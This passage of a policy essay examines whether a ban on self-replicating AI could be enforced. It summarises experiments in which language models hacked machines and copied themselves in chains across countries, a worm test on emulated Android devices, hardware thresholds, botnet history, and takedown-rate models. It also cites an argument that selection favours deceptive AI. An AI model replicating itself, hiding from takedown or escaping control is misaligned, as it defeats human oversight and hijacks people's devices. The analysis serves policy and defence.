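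The people charged include employees of the companies that are supposed to guard the supply. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in connection with 130 servers containing Nvidia's newer B300 chips, and described a senior Nvidia manager as the central figure (China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026)). Having few suppliers makes a market easier to watch, but it also lets one corrupt manager divert a large quantity of chips.

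### What the crackdown did to prices

Late in 2025, a B300 server sold in China for about 4 million yuan, or roughly $570,000. The Next Web (2026) gives an American price of about $550,000, so smuggling had added almost nothing to the price. By April 2026 the Chinese price was about 7 million yuan, or $1 million. Industry sources cited in *Prices of Nvidia’s B300 server at $1 million in China* (Pan, Mo and Chen, 2026) linked the rise to a crackdown on smuggling and strong demand. Later figures in OODA Loop's *Nvidia’s banned AI chips double in price on China’s black market* put the Chinese price above 8 million yuan and the American price at about $400,000, which would mean Chinese buyers were paying nearly three times as much.

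The rise in China's black-market Nvidia prices after the smuggling crackdown is a better result than American police achieved against cocaine, which became cheaper as they imprisoned more dealers. A single arrest may do more damage to a market with a few very large suppliers. But prices also rose because China's customs service was holding up chips that Washington had approved, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. Even servers with five-year-old A100 chips had tripled in price.

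The research group C4ADS (2026) reported in September that restricted chips were still reaching China, some through universities. In October, federal agents arrested a California business owner accused of helping to smuggle servers worth more than $300 million, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.

### The November 2026 rule on renting chips

Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries over the internet, which was mostly legal. Since 2009, the Commerce Department had held that providing computing power this way was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS (2026), the department's export-control bureau, says the November 19 rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips.

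Under the new rule, an exporter needs a license if it knows advanced chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The requirement also applies when a data center changes how it uses chips it already has. Morrison Foerster notes that data centers already serving such customers have 90 days to get a license. Exporters also need licenses to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States.

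"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. For an H200 at 8 bits, that is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832, so the threshold equals about 758 H200s. A customer could run 94 copies of the trillion-parameter model, each on its own eight-chip server, and stay below the threshold.

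The rule was written to slow down Chinese AI companies. It would rarely catch an AI system that copies itself, because it depends on where the customer has its headquarters, and such a system has none. But it makes chip sellers and data centers responsible for knowing who uses the hardware, and a replication ban would need a similar duty. A ban would also need a far lower threshold, so many more honest customers would have to prove who they are.

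Some server companies already resent the extra work of preventing chip smuggling. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin, an executive at a server company with customers in Malaysia, who worries about "vilifying an entire region". Nvidia has also said it will require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use software that confirms where its chips are. The software currently monitors more than 100,000 chips, a small fraction of those in use. It is meant to show that a chip has not moved to a forbidden country, but an AI system can copy itself without moving any chips.

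### Why replicators would have different buyers

Chip smuggling shows that some hardware gets past controls when rich companies want it. Smugglers moved servers that weighed more than 100 kilograms each, and the sellers could afford warehouses full of fake servers because each real one was worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Few of the people who might want a replicator have that much money, and in most countries they would not need smugglers. They could buy or rent the same chips legally and would break the ban only when they started the model, just as cannabis growers bought their lamps in ordinary shops. A replication ban is therefore unlikely to create a black market in chips, though it might add a few customers to the existing one in China, where legal supply is short.

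The smuggling cases suggest that small numbers of copies could go unnoticed, since inspectors who could mistake thousands of dummies for real servers could easily miss one real server running a banned model. Enforcement can also be slow. The alleged Super Micro scheme began around 2024, and the arrests came in March 2026. Epoch AI points out that catching a repeat smuggler often reveals his earlier shipments, so late detection still has some value. But if a self-copying model were detected late, there might already be many copies.

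Hidden growth would be expensive for a large model, though. If a trillion-parameter replicator started with one copy and doubled every month, it would have 4,096 copies after a year, using about 33,000 chips and 42 megawatts. That could go unnoticed if the copies were spread over many data centers. But at $576 a day per copy, renting the chips would cost about $2.4 million a day. The replicator would have to earn that money or steal computing power from owners who might notice the loss. A smaller model would cost less to run, so a ban that made large machines harder to get would favor smaller replicators, much as prohibition led growers to breed stronger cannabis.

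## Small models on ordinary and hijacked devices

A model with a trillion parameters needs a server that investigators have some chance of finding, but one with 27 billion fits on a single data-center chip, or on a good gaming card with its weights stored at 4 bits each. Once models of that size can replicate by themselves, enforcers lose much of the advantage they get from large models' hardware needs. In 2026, researchers at Palisade Research tested small models on servers with AI chips, and researchers at Anthropic tested them on cheap household electronics.

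### Copying from server to server

In April 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, 86 tasks that test the separate skills an AI needs to copy itself, such as obtaining computing power, getting weights out of a secure system and keeping a copy running. Five leading models of the time completed many of the tasks, but the researchers concluded that none was yet a credible threat.

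In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested the whole sequence. They told an agent to break into a second machine and set up a working copy of a model there without further help. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests.

The open-weight models, all from the Qwen family made by the Chinese company Alibaba, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they had to install Qwen3.5-122B instead. In Qwen names, the number before the B is the parameter count in billions.

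| Model | Where it ran | Success, leaving out refusals | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Two H100 chips | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | One A100 chip | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | One A100 chip | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | One A100 chip | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's service | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic's service | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's service | 81% | 72% |
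| GPT-5 | OpenAI's service | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | OpenAI's service | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI's service | 33% | 15% |

The last two columns differ because some models often refused to attack. For open-weight models, the higher figure is probably the better guide, because anyone determined to build a replicator can retrain the model not to refuse.

Among the Qwen models, a newer version helped more than a larger size. Qwen3.6-27B did better than Qwen3.5-122B, which has more than four times as many parameters. The 35-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from zero to 13 percent between versions 3.5 and 3.6. Qwen3.6-27B tied with GPT-5.4, but the comparison favored Qwen. GPT-5.4 had to move and install about 119 GB of weights, while Qwen3.6-27B probably had less than half as much to copy.

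Air and colleagues also let the copies make copies. In a single demonstration, they started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada, and it copied itself to a machine in the United States. That copy made another in Finland, which made another in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and the last copy was still working when the researchers stopped the experiment. In a longer series with Qwen3.5-122B, the first copies succeeded in 9 percent of their attempts to make another, and the next generation succeeded in 6 percent, again excluding refusals.

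These were tests of ability, so the researchers told the models to replicate and gave them the target's address. They also built each target with one deliberate weakness and none of the defenses a company would normally have.

The targets also all had suitable AI chips, which few servers reachable from the internet have. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding machines with such chips that the model can break into.

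That obstacle does not affect someone who rents or buys the hardware. Air and colleagues put the rent for a single A100 at $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day, compared with $576 for the eight-chip server in the last section's example. A self-sovereign agent running its own small model would therefore need less than a tenth of the income. A cloud company could still check who was renting the chip, but nobody checks what people do with a gaming PC. Air and colleagues note that the two Qwen3.6 models are small enough to run on a top consumer graphics card, and a PC with such a card usually draws less than a kilowatt.

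### Fifteen TV boxes

In October 2025 the newsletter Import AI (2025) suggested that malware built on language models would have to draw its computing power from the machines it infected, because the models are so large and need so much of it. Researchers from the University of Toronto and other institutions have since built such a prototype. According to Clark in *Import AI 467*, their virus runs open-weight models on the graphics chips of infected computers and uses them to find more computers to infect.

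*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, Anthropic, October 12, 2026) examines whether a replicator could manage without powerful chips.

In one experiment, a 9-billion-parameter model got inference running on 8 of 9 unfamiliar types of hardware. According to the Chinese news article *Claude团队又搞事* (华尔街见闻, 2026), it installed a different, 8-billion-parameter model, and the hardware included a Mac, a gaming card and a small hobbyist computer. Conventional malware usually works only on the kinds of device its author planned for. A replicator that can work out how to use an unfamiliar device has many more possible hosts.

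Small models also got better at this task when they left notes for later copies. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that their success rate rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones. A replicator might therefore become more capable without becoming larger.

In another experiment, Zhou and Freeman bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each. Each box had 4 GB of memory, too little for Google's 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, so the researchers split the model across all 15. It produced 0.39 tokens a second, or roughly 25,000 words a day. The $6,000 home computer in the last section ran a model 26 times as large and was at least 15 times as fast. The researchers set up the TV boxes themselves, so the experiment shows that a model can run on such devices but not what it can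 do there.

The spreading test used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, on a network cut off from the internet. The researchers started an AI worm on one machine. The worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next, had to find the other machines and get a model running on each. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. It reached seven in the other, 华尔街见闻 reports. Smaller open-weight models could do individual steps but never completed the sequence.

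Zhou and Freeman acknowledge two major simplifications, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). The imitation devices had an open port that required no login, so the success rate is an upper bound on the real-world rate. GLM-5.2 was also too large for the devices, so it ran on a separate server and spread a smaller model instead of itself. That smaller model probably could not have carried on alone. "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator", Zhou and Freeman write, as quoted in Saxton's *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (2026).

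### What two million hijacked devices could do

Criminals already control large numbers of cheap devices. 华尔街见闻 cites Kimwolf, a botnet that had more than two million devices at its peak, many of them off-brand TV boxes. Zhou and Freeman calculated that this many devices could run about 133,000 copies of a model like Gemma 4, with 15 devices running each copy.

The network would be less powerful than that number of copies suggests. The article puts the combined output at 80,000 tokens a second, about as much as 40 H100 chips could produce. At the measured speed of 0.39 tokens a second per group, the total would be only about 52,000. Even the higher figure is what five eight-chip servers could produce, and anyone could rent those for less than $3,000 a day at the last section's prices. Hijacking two million devices would therefore give a replicator little computing power, though it would make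 the replicator very hard to remove.

The laboratory speed would also be hard to match in people's homes. The 15 boxes shared one local network, but hardly any household has 15, so most groups would have to work over slower internet connections. Each box holds a different piece of the model, so a group stops if one box goes offline and no spare has the same piece. If each box had a 5 percent chance of being off on a given day, a group of 15 would have a 54 percent chance of missing at least one. Spares would help, but they would leave fewer boxes to run other copies.

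### Which objections concern hardware

Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, replied on X that "the experiment was engineered to succeed" and still had not shown what its headline claimed. Nolan reports that Kurtzer objected that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, the instructions explicitly told them to spread, and the target machines were open to anyone. Kurtzer concluded that the experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register raised similar objections, according to The Dispute Index.

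The objection about hacking is fair, because getting in through an open port doesn't show that a model can break into a device whose owner has secured it. But this doesn't affect how much hardware a replicator needs. Weak security on these devices also exists outside the laboratory, since criminals took over millions of TV boxes without a language model to help them.

The models also lacked agency, as they did in Palisade's experiments. Air and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously in its tests, even as success rates there rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. This makes an accidental escape less likely, but it does little to reduce the risk from people who release a replicator on purpose, because they would tell it to replicate. They would also still need a computer of the same size.

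Kurtzer's claim that the experiments did not show self-replication matters most for the question of what hardware a replicator needs. In the spreading test, a large model on a separate server did the reasoning. If every replicator needed such a server, investigators could stop the infected devices from spreading the model by shutting that server down. The TV boxes are not a counterexample, because the model on them was not trying to copy itself.

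In Palisade's experiments, Qwen3.6-27B moved its own weights, and its copies directed the next attack without any larger model. However, the model and its copies ran on data-center chips. Neither group showed a model that could both run on household devices and spread from them without help.

### How quickly small models catch up

Zhou and Freeman expect that gap to close soon. They roughly estimate that if small models keep improving at their historical rate, models with 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026. GLM-5.2 came out in June, according to PulseAugur's *US restricts Anthropic's 'Mythos-class' AI, Zhipu AI releases open-weight GLM-5.2*, so the forecast implies a lag of about six months. The lag behind the strongest private models may be longer.

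Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on a single gaming card did as well on general tests of knowledge and reasoning as the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that developers may tune small models to do well on such tests, in which case the lag in practical work would be somewhat longer.

Palisade's results are consistent with small models lagging leading ones by less than a year, at least in replication. In tests published in May 2026, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded far more often than Claude Opus 4, a leading model released in May 2025, but much less often than Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

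A ban that relies on controlling large hardware could work for roughly the length of this lag. Suppose that the first model able to spread through ordinary company networks appears in January 2027 and needs eight data-center chips. With a lag of nine months, a model that can do the same on a gaming PC would arrive around October. Checks on cloud customers and chip buyers could stop most would-be replicators until then, but afterwards would miss anyone with a good PC.

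Governments rarely act that fast. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025.

Limits based on training have a similar weakness. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations needed to train a model as

6 × parameters × training tokens

Alibaba said it trained its Qwen3 models in 2025 on about 36 trillion tokens. Training a model with 27 billion parameters on that much text would take about 5.8 × 10^24 operations, a little over half the 10^25 threshold in both the Sanders bill and the European AI Act. The threshold would not cover such a model even if the model could replicate as well as last year's largest models.

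A small model that catches up with an older model is not always as dangerous as the older one was. Companies can use the strongest models to find and repair weaknesses in their software, so a small model with last year's hacking skills may face better-defended targets. It would also struggle to earn money if lawful competitors were using better models. But installing a model on a computer does not get harder as other AI improves, and the makers of cheap TV boxes rarely fix their software, so better defenses will probably reach companies before they reach household devices.

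A replication ban would not by itself lengthen the lag, because developers could keep improving small models for lawful customers. A pause on training the largest models might, since developers often train small models on the output of larger ones. Neither measure would recall weights that people had already downloaded. Once a small model that can replicate is public, a later ban can reduce the number of people who run it, but replication will no longer require large hardware.

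Yudkowsky and Soares accept a version of this problem on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they argue that controls would have to be more onerous and would not last as long if powerful AI could run on consumer hardware. Their plan would also forbid publishing research on more efficient AI methods, which could delay the day when consumer hardware is enough.

They are mainly concerned with people building superintelligence, which might still require an enormous training run. A replicator only has to run a model that somebody else has trained, which takes far less hardware than training one. Hardware controls are therefore likely to stop working against replicators sooner than against the development of superintelligence.

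### How a ban could favor small replicators

A ban enforced through data centers would give people a reason to choose models that run elsewhere. Someone evading it could use a model that fits on a gaming card, store the weights in fewer bits, or divide the model among many hijacked devices. Each choice would make a copy easier to hide but worse at its work. A smaller model makes more mistakes over a long series of steps, as the models that failed to finish the spreading test did. It is also slow on very cheap hardware. If setting up a copy required an agent to write 20,000 tokens (an invented figure), a group of TV boxes would need about 14 hours just to write them.

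The smallest devices can run only models with limited ability, as one home test shows. On October 20, Saxton installed a Google model with 1 billion parameters on the small computer with 4 GB of memory that controls his lights. It wrote about 13 tokens a second, faster than he could read, and passed six of his eight checks. But when he told it to operate only three listed devices and refuse requests for any others, it tried to switch on an unlisted garage light. He had a version with 4 billion parameters ready, but it would not fit in memory alongside the computer's normal work.

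A model that cannot keep to a list of three devices is unlikely to break into a company's network. Saxton's test was brief, and a model of that size may do better next year. For now, the devices that are easiest to hide on can hold only very weak models, unless many devices share a larger model, which would run slowly.

The comparison with stronger cannabis is therefore only partly right. A replicator that moves from a server to a TV box is easier to hide, but each copy can do less. By the critics' argument, the hidden version should be worse for the public, but here that depends on whether the copies' greater numbers and longer survival outweigh their reduced ability.

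A ban would also add little to the pressure to make models smaller. Phone makers want assistants that work offline, and every company that serves an AI model saves money if a smaller one will do. Unlike cannabis growers, who had no legal market pushing them toward compact cannabis, AI developers have a very large legal market for compact models. Small models will therefore keep improving whether or not governments ban replication. The ban would mostly affect which models replicators use.

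Replicators might also avoid having to choose between staying hidden and being capable. Small copies could sit on household devices and pay for access to a large, lawful model for difficult tasks. The large model would not be a copy, and the company running it might see only an ordinary customer. But the copies would then depend on an account that the company could close, just as the worm in Anthropic's test depended on its separate server.

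## Finding and removing copies that make more copies

A replicator spread across household devices would run without a data center and would barely affect anyone's electricity bill. Zhou and Freeman expect it to be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off. Enforcers would have to find the copies and remove them faster than they multiplied.

### Who would report the offense

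The buyer and seller in a drug sale are both willing, so neither calls the police. Detectives therefore pay informants, bargain with arrested dealers and buy drugs undercover.

The owner of a hijacked computer may complain about a copy running on it, but a hosting company that receives its rent on time has no reason to complain about a copy renting its server. Someone who runs a copy at home out of devotion to it will try to protect it. If a self-copying system has no customers, undercover officers also can't pose as buyers, as they do in drug cases.

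Illicit cryptocurrency mining gives some idea of how often people notice that their computers have been hijacked. Both the miners and a replicator would need a lot of processing power for as long as possible without the owner finding out. In 2019 Sergio Pastrana and Guillermo Suarez-Tangil examined about 1.2 million samples of mining malware from a twelve-year period. By following payments to the criminals' wallets, they linked more than 4 percent of all Monero, a cryptocurrency that ordinary processors can mine, to illicit mining. Some campaigns earned millions of dollars, which would have been difficult if most owners had cleaned their machines within days. But the study tracked payments, so it didn't measure what share of owners noticed.

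Even a technically skilled company can miss a cryptocurrency miner. In 2018 the security firm RedLock found one in Tesla's cloud account, where the intruders had kept processor use low to avoid attention. A high bill can alert customers who pay for computing by the hour, but the owner of an infected TV box gets no such warning. The security company Sysdig estimated in 2022 that a miner costs its victim about $53 in cloud charges for every dollar it earns.

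Some victims notice an infection but don't fix its cause. In 2019, researchers at the security firm Guardicore got into a server belonging to Smominru, a cryptocurrency-mining botnet. Smominru had infected about 90,000 computers in one month, and about a quarter of its victims had been reinfected. They had presumably deleted the program without fixing the weakness that let it in.

Some owners who notice a copy on their machine won't tell the police. In 2022 FBI agents secretly entered the servers of Hive, a gang that locked victims' files and demanded payment, and found that only about a fifth of the victims had reported the attack to law enforcement, though all of them must have noticed it. If half (an invented figure) of the owners of hijacked machines noticed a copy and a fifth of those reported it, police would hear about one copy in ten. An owner who wipes the machine without reporting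 it removes that copy, but investigators don't learn that a replicator exists.

Investigators have one method that drug police lack, which is to pose as a victim instead of a buyer. A program that spreads by breaking in has to approach strangers' computers, so researchers can set up a decoy machine, called a honeypot, and wait for an attack. They can also watch blocks of unused internet addresses, which legitimate software rarely contacts. This would not reveal copies that rent their servers. To find those, police might have to pose as a cheap hosting company that asks no questions.

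Some agents could also copy themselves without moving any weights. The forum post *Personality Self-Replicators* describes agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source framework. Each agent consists of a few text files and sends prompts to a model running elsewhere. Copying the files would not create the conspicuous traffic that copying a large model would. But an agent that uses a commercial model still depends on an account that the company can close. A replication ban would have to define an AI system broadly enough to include agents that can copy themselves without copying the model's weights.

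### The race between copying and takedown

When police seize drugs, new supply arrives only if customers pay for it. Surviving copies of an AI can replace the lost ones themselves. Qu and colleagues describe this as a race, in which a family of copies persists if

λ(spawn) > λ(takedown)

Here λ(spawn) is the rate at which copies start new working copies, and λ(takedown) is the rate at which somebody disables them.

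Zhou and Freeman suggest that a replicator on household devices might double in number over a period of "days". Suppose the doubling time is three days when nobody interferes. The number of copies after t days is then the starting number multiplied by e^(gt), where g is the growth rate:

g = ln 2 / 3 = 0.23 a day

Takedowns reduce this growth rate. If each copy lasts L days on average, enforcers remove about 1/L of the copies each day, and the growth rate falls to g − 1/L. With g at 0.23 per day, the population shrinks only if L is less than 1/0.23, or about 4.3 days. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 copies over 30 days, assuming there are enough devices for them.

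| Average life of a copy | Copies after 30 days |
|---|---|
| No takedowns | 1,024,000 |
| 10 days | 51,000 |
| 5 days | 2,500 |
| 4 days | 570 |
| 3 days | 46 |
| 2 days | Fewer than 1 |

One large sweep achieves little unless steady removal follows. If the number of copies doubles about every three days and police disable 90 percent of them in a day, the rest have to multiply tenfold to restore the old number, which takes 3.3 doublings, or about ten days. Removing 99 percent delays the recovery by only another ten days.

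How quickly copies must be removed depends on how fast they replicate. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that each successful jump in Palisade's chain of copies took about 50 minutes on average. If a population doubled every 50 minutes, takedowns would have to come within 72 minutes on average to stop the growth, which few companies could manage. Palisade gave its model targets with deliberate weaknesses, so copying would probably be slower elsewhere.

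An agent that pays for its own computing may copy itself even more slowly. The self-sovereign agent in the earlier example saved $6 a day. If a new copy needed $72 to start, enough to run it for three days, the agent would need 12 days to save for one. The population would then double every 12 days, and cloud companies could shrink it by closing accounts after an average of 17 days. Enforcers therefore have much more time to stop replicators that pay for computing than those that break into computers.

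### What limits growth

No population keeps doubling forever. If the number of copies doubled every three days, one would become about a trillion in four months, far more than there are computers for them to use.

Growth would slow well before that. If copies try devices at random, more of their attempts will reach devices that already have a copy as they spread. Suppose each copy lasts ten days. At first it makes 2.3 copies in that time, but once 57 percent of the vulnerable devices are occupied, it makes only one. The population then stays at that level if devices become vulnerable again after somebody cleans them, as happened with many of Smominru's victims.

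Closing security holes lowers that ceiling and slows growth. If manufacturers fixed half the vulnerable devices, each copy would take about twice as long to find a new host, and takedowns could come after 8.7 days on average instead of 4.3. This would help as much as doubling the speed of removal, and it wouldn't require anyone to find any copies. Since April 2024, Britain has forbidden manufacturers to sell connected consumer devices with a shared default password.

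Patching may work less well against AI worms than against older ones. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, who built the University of Toronto's experimental worm, point out that older worms such as WannaCry relied on vulnerabilities chosen in advance. Such a worm cannot spread once owners patch those vulnerabilities. The Toronto worm plans a separate attack for each computer, so fixing one flaw protects only machines with no other weakness that it can find.

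Computing costs also limit copies that rent their servers, since their total bill doubles each time their number does.

### Why a little more enforcement could matter a lot

Partly enforcing a drug ban still does some good, because it raises the price somewhat and people buy somewhat less. Enforcement against copies that make more copies can have almost no lasting effect until it removes copies faster than they are made, and then it can have a very large one. In the table, cutting a copy's average life from five days to four makes the number of copies shrink instead of grow. A small difference in budget could therefore decide whether a replication ban fails or succeeds almost completely.

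Qu and colleagues argue that control by governments and cloud companies affects the "prevalence, not existence" of self-sovereign agents. That is plausible for new launches, since somebody can always start another from a stored file. But by their formula, a family of copies dies out if takedowns stay ahead of copying. If copies last three days on average, each launch leads to an average of about 3.3 copies, including the first. At four days, the average is 13. A ban that kept takedowns ahead of copying would still face repeated outbreaks, but they would usually be small.

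Enforcers also have limited staff. If they can remove 1,000 copies a day, they can keep up with a population of about 4,300, which adds 1,000 copies a day at a daily growth rate of 0.23. A population that starts from one copy would pass 4,300 in 36 days. From then on, the same staff would fall further behind every day. This resembles Caulkins and Reuter's suggestion that drug enforcement is better at keeping a small market small than at shrinking a large one, but a population of copies may stay small enough to contain for only weeks.

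Worldwide averages can also mislead. Suppose nine-tenths of vulnerable devices are in countries that enforce a ban, where copies last two days, and the rest are in countries that don't, where copies last 20 days. If copies spread at random around the world, they last 3.8 days on average, and their number shrinks. But if copies in the countries without enforcement spread mostly within those countries, each makes about 4.6 others before somebody removes it. Their number then grows there, and copies keep spreading abroad. According to The Decoder, Palisade's researchers expect shutting down an agent that has spread across several countries to be a "jurisdictional nightmare".

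### What happened to earlier self-copying programs

Releasing a program that copies itself onto other people's computers has been a crime in the United States since at least the 1980s. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released one on November 2, 1988. It reached several thousand computers. A common but rough estimate is 6,000, which was then a tenth of the internet.

The Morris worm usually didn't install itself on a machine that already had a copy. But Morris expected administrators to fake the signal that a copy was present, so he had the worm install itself anyway one time in seven. Computers filled up with copies and slowed to a halt, which made the infection obvious. Programmers at several universities circulated fixes within about a day, and most machines were clean within days. A jury convicted Morris in 1990 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and the judge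 sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

The worm was almost completely removed, though the trial had nothing to do with it. Removal worked because the internet was small, many of its administrators knew one another, and the worm copied itself so much that people noticed it.

The Conficker worm was much harder to get rid of. It appeared in November 2008, about a month after Microsoft had patched the main flaw it used, and infected millions of Windows computers. Security companies and internet registries worked together to block the web addresses where infected machines checked for instructions. The worm's makers responded with a version that generated 50,000 possible addresses a day, so the defenders had to coordinate with registries for more than 100 countries. They largely succeeded, and the makers abandoned the worm.

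Hadi Asghari, Michael Ciere and Michel van Eeten found in 2015 that the Conficker worm still infected nearly a million machines after six years. National cleanup campaigns had no visible effect, and people seemed to clean infected machines more slowly than they replaced old Windows XP computers. Blocking orders from the worm's makers had made the copies mostly harmless, so some internet providers may not have thought it worth contacting customers. Blocking orders would do less against an AI that carried its own model, because its copies could work without them.

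A worm version of the spying program PlugX also kept running after its makers lost interest in it. In 2023 the French security company Sekoia paid $7 to take over the internet address that infected machines contacted, and found that about 100,000 of them contacted it each day. The program could delete itself on command, so Sekoia and French police used that command to organize a cleanup. The US Justice Department announced in January 2025 that the FBI had removed PlugX from 4,258 American computers. The FBI needed warrants because it was altering private computers without asking their owners, and the warrants covered only machines in the United States.

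The Mirai malware, which appeared in August 2016, copied itself very quickly. It got into cameras, routers and similar devices by trying about 60 common passwords. Researchers monitoring 4.7 million unused internet addresses later worked out that it infected about 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, at first doubling roughly every 75 minutes. The number of infected devices then leveled off at between 200,000 and 300,000 before new versions pushed it to about 600,000.

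Restarting a device removed Mirai, because it stayed only in temporary memory. But if the owner hadn't changed the password, the device could be infected again within minutes. One of Mirai's makers published its source code at the end of September 2016, apparently to make it harder to prove who had written it. Three young Americans later pleaded guilty, and in 2018 a judge sentenced each of them to five years' probation after they had helped the FBI with other cases. By then many other people were using the code. Aisuru, a botnet built partly on it, carried out attacks of nearly 30 terabits per second in 2025, which were records at the time.

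In the most recent large botnet takedown, in late October 2026, Google and other companies shut down XCPE, a backdoor in more than 1.3 million TV set-top boxes. Google's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) concludes with high confidence that the boxes' manufacturer, Videostrong Technology, created and ran it for money. Videostrong sold access to criminals and loaded their software onto the boxes. That software committed advertising fraud, installed more malware and let strangers send traffic through people's home internet connections.

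Google also acted against the web domains these criminals used and expects this to cut them off from at least 10 million more devices. XCPE seems to have reached the boxes through their maker and not by copying itself, so the defenders didn't have to remove copies faster than it made new ones. They could disable a huge network at once because it depended on central servers, which the replicator that Zhou and Freeman describe would not have. The case also shows that a box's manufacturer may be a willing host even when its owner is not.

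These cases give little reason to think that punishing the people who write worms removes copies. Morris's worm was gone before his trial, defenders failed to find Conficker's makers, and Mirai kept spreading after three guilty pleas. Patching, replacing old devices and taking control of central servers did more to remove copies. Punishment may have deterred other people from releasing worms, but nobody can measure that effect.

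### Whether the bans created a black market

Hijacked computers are sold on a black market. In 2011 Juan Caballero and colleagues infiltrated services that install customers' malware on other people's machines for a fee. A thousand installations cost between $100 and $180 in the United States and Britain and as little as $7 in parts of Asia, so access to an American computer cost less than 20 cents. Cocaine costs many times what it would in a legal market, but the ban on hijacking computers has evidently not made access to them expensive, probably because so many are badly protected.

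It is hard to blame the ban for this market. Heroin was sold legally before governments prohibited it, but there was never a comparable legal trade in access to strangers' computers for a ban to drive underground. The buyers want to commit fraud, send spam or attack websites, most of which would still be illegal if worms were legal. Like the market in stolen cars, this one exists because the theft is profitable.

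The critics' worry that a ban would drive research away has slightly more support. When Germany outlawed the making and distribution of hacking tools in 2007, some security researchers withdrew their programs or moved their websites abroad. The country's Constitutional Court later said the law covered only software designed for crime. A replication ban with a vague definition could have a similar effect on people who study replicators.

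Few people, if any, argue that legalizing harmful worms would reduce the damage they do, but people have long argued about useful ones. John Shoch and Jon Hupp described some of the earliest in 1982, when they worked at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto. Their worm programs used idle computers in the building at night, with the company's approval. One night a small worm malfunctioned, and in the morning the researchers found dozens of crashed machines. They stopped every copy with an emergency command they had prepared.

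Fred Cohen, whose research in the 1980s helped define the computer virus, argued in 1991 that self-copying programs could do useful maintenance. Vesselin Bontchev, a Bulgarian virus expert, replied in 1994 that, among other problems, nobody can easily recall faulty copies, the computers' owners haven't agreed to them, and an ordinary program can usually do the same job.

The worm Welchia is evidence for Bontchev's view. Somebody released it in August 2003 to remove a harmful worm called Blaster and install Microsoft's patch. It produced so much traffic that it disrupted Air Canada's check-in system and a US Navy network. Hajime, a worm from 2016, seems to have been less disruptive. It spread to perhaps 300,000 devices, closed some of the openings that Mirai used, and left a message saying that its author was "just a white hat", meaning a well-intentioned hacker. But owners could not check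 this, and the author could have changed the program's purpose later.

Legalization would therefore do little about replicators that break into computers. The case for allowing some copying is stronger when every host's owner has agreed to it and somebody can stop all the copies, as at Xerox.

### Selection among the survivors

Enforcement removes the copies that are easiest to find, so the survivors are harder to find than average. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 copies last three days on average, while the other ten hide better and last ten days on average. Each copy makes an average of 0.23 new copies a day, and the new copies hide as well as their parents.

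The total number of copies falls to about 260 over almost three weeks. Then the well-hidden copies outnumber the others, and the total grows to about 26,000 by day 60, with nearly all of them well hidden. An agency that reviewed its results after two weeks would see the total falling and think its removals were working.

In this example, enforcement has not backfired. Without it, the ten well-hidden copies alone would have become more than 10 million by day 60, if there were enough devices. Takedowns would help the well-hidden copies only if the ordinary copies had been holding them back. That could happen when vulnerable devices are scarce, since one program can keep another off a device. Mirai, for example, killed rival malware on devices it infected. Removing ordinary copies might then free devices for copies that are harder to remove.

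Selection could do more damage if it also produced new ways of hiding. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems will undergo natural selection because they vary, pass on their traits and differ in how well they spread. He gives the example of companies that tell their AI agents "don't get caught breaking the law" instead of "don't break the law". These companies have more options and will generally do better, so others copy them. He expects the most successful AI systems to be selfish and deceptive even if nobody designs them to be.

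Hendrycks is writing about competition between companies and between armed forces, not police work. His reasoning seems to fit a replication ban even better, because getting caught would end a copy's line. But he also imagines AI generations that last minutes, whereas a replicator that doubles every three days would go through only about 120 generations a year.

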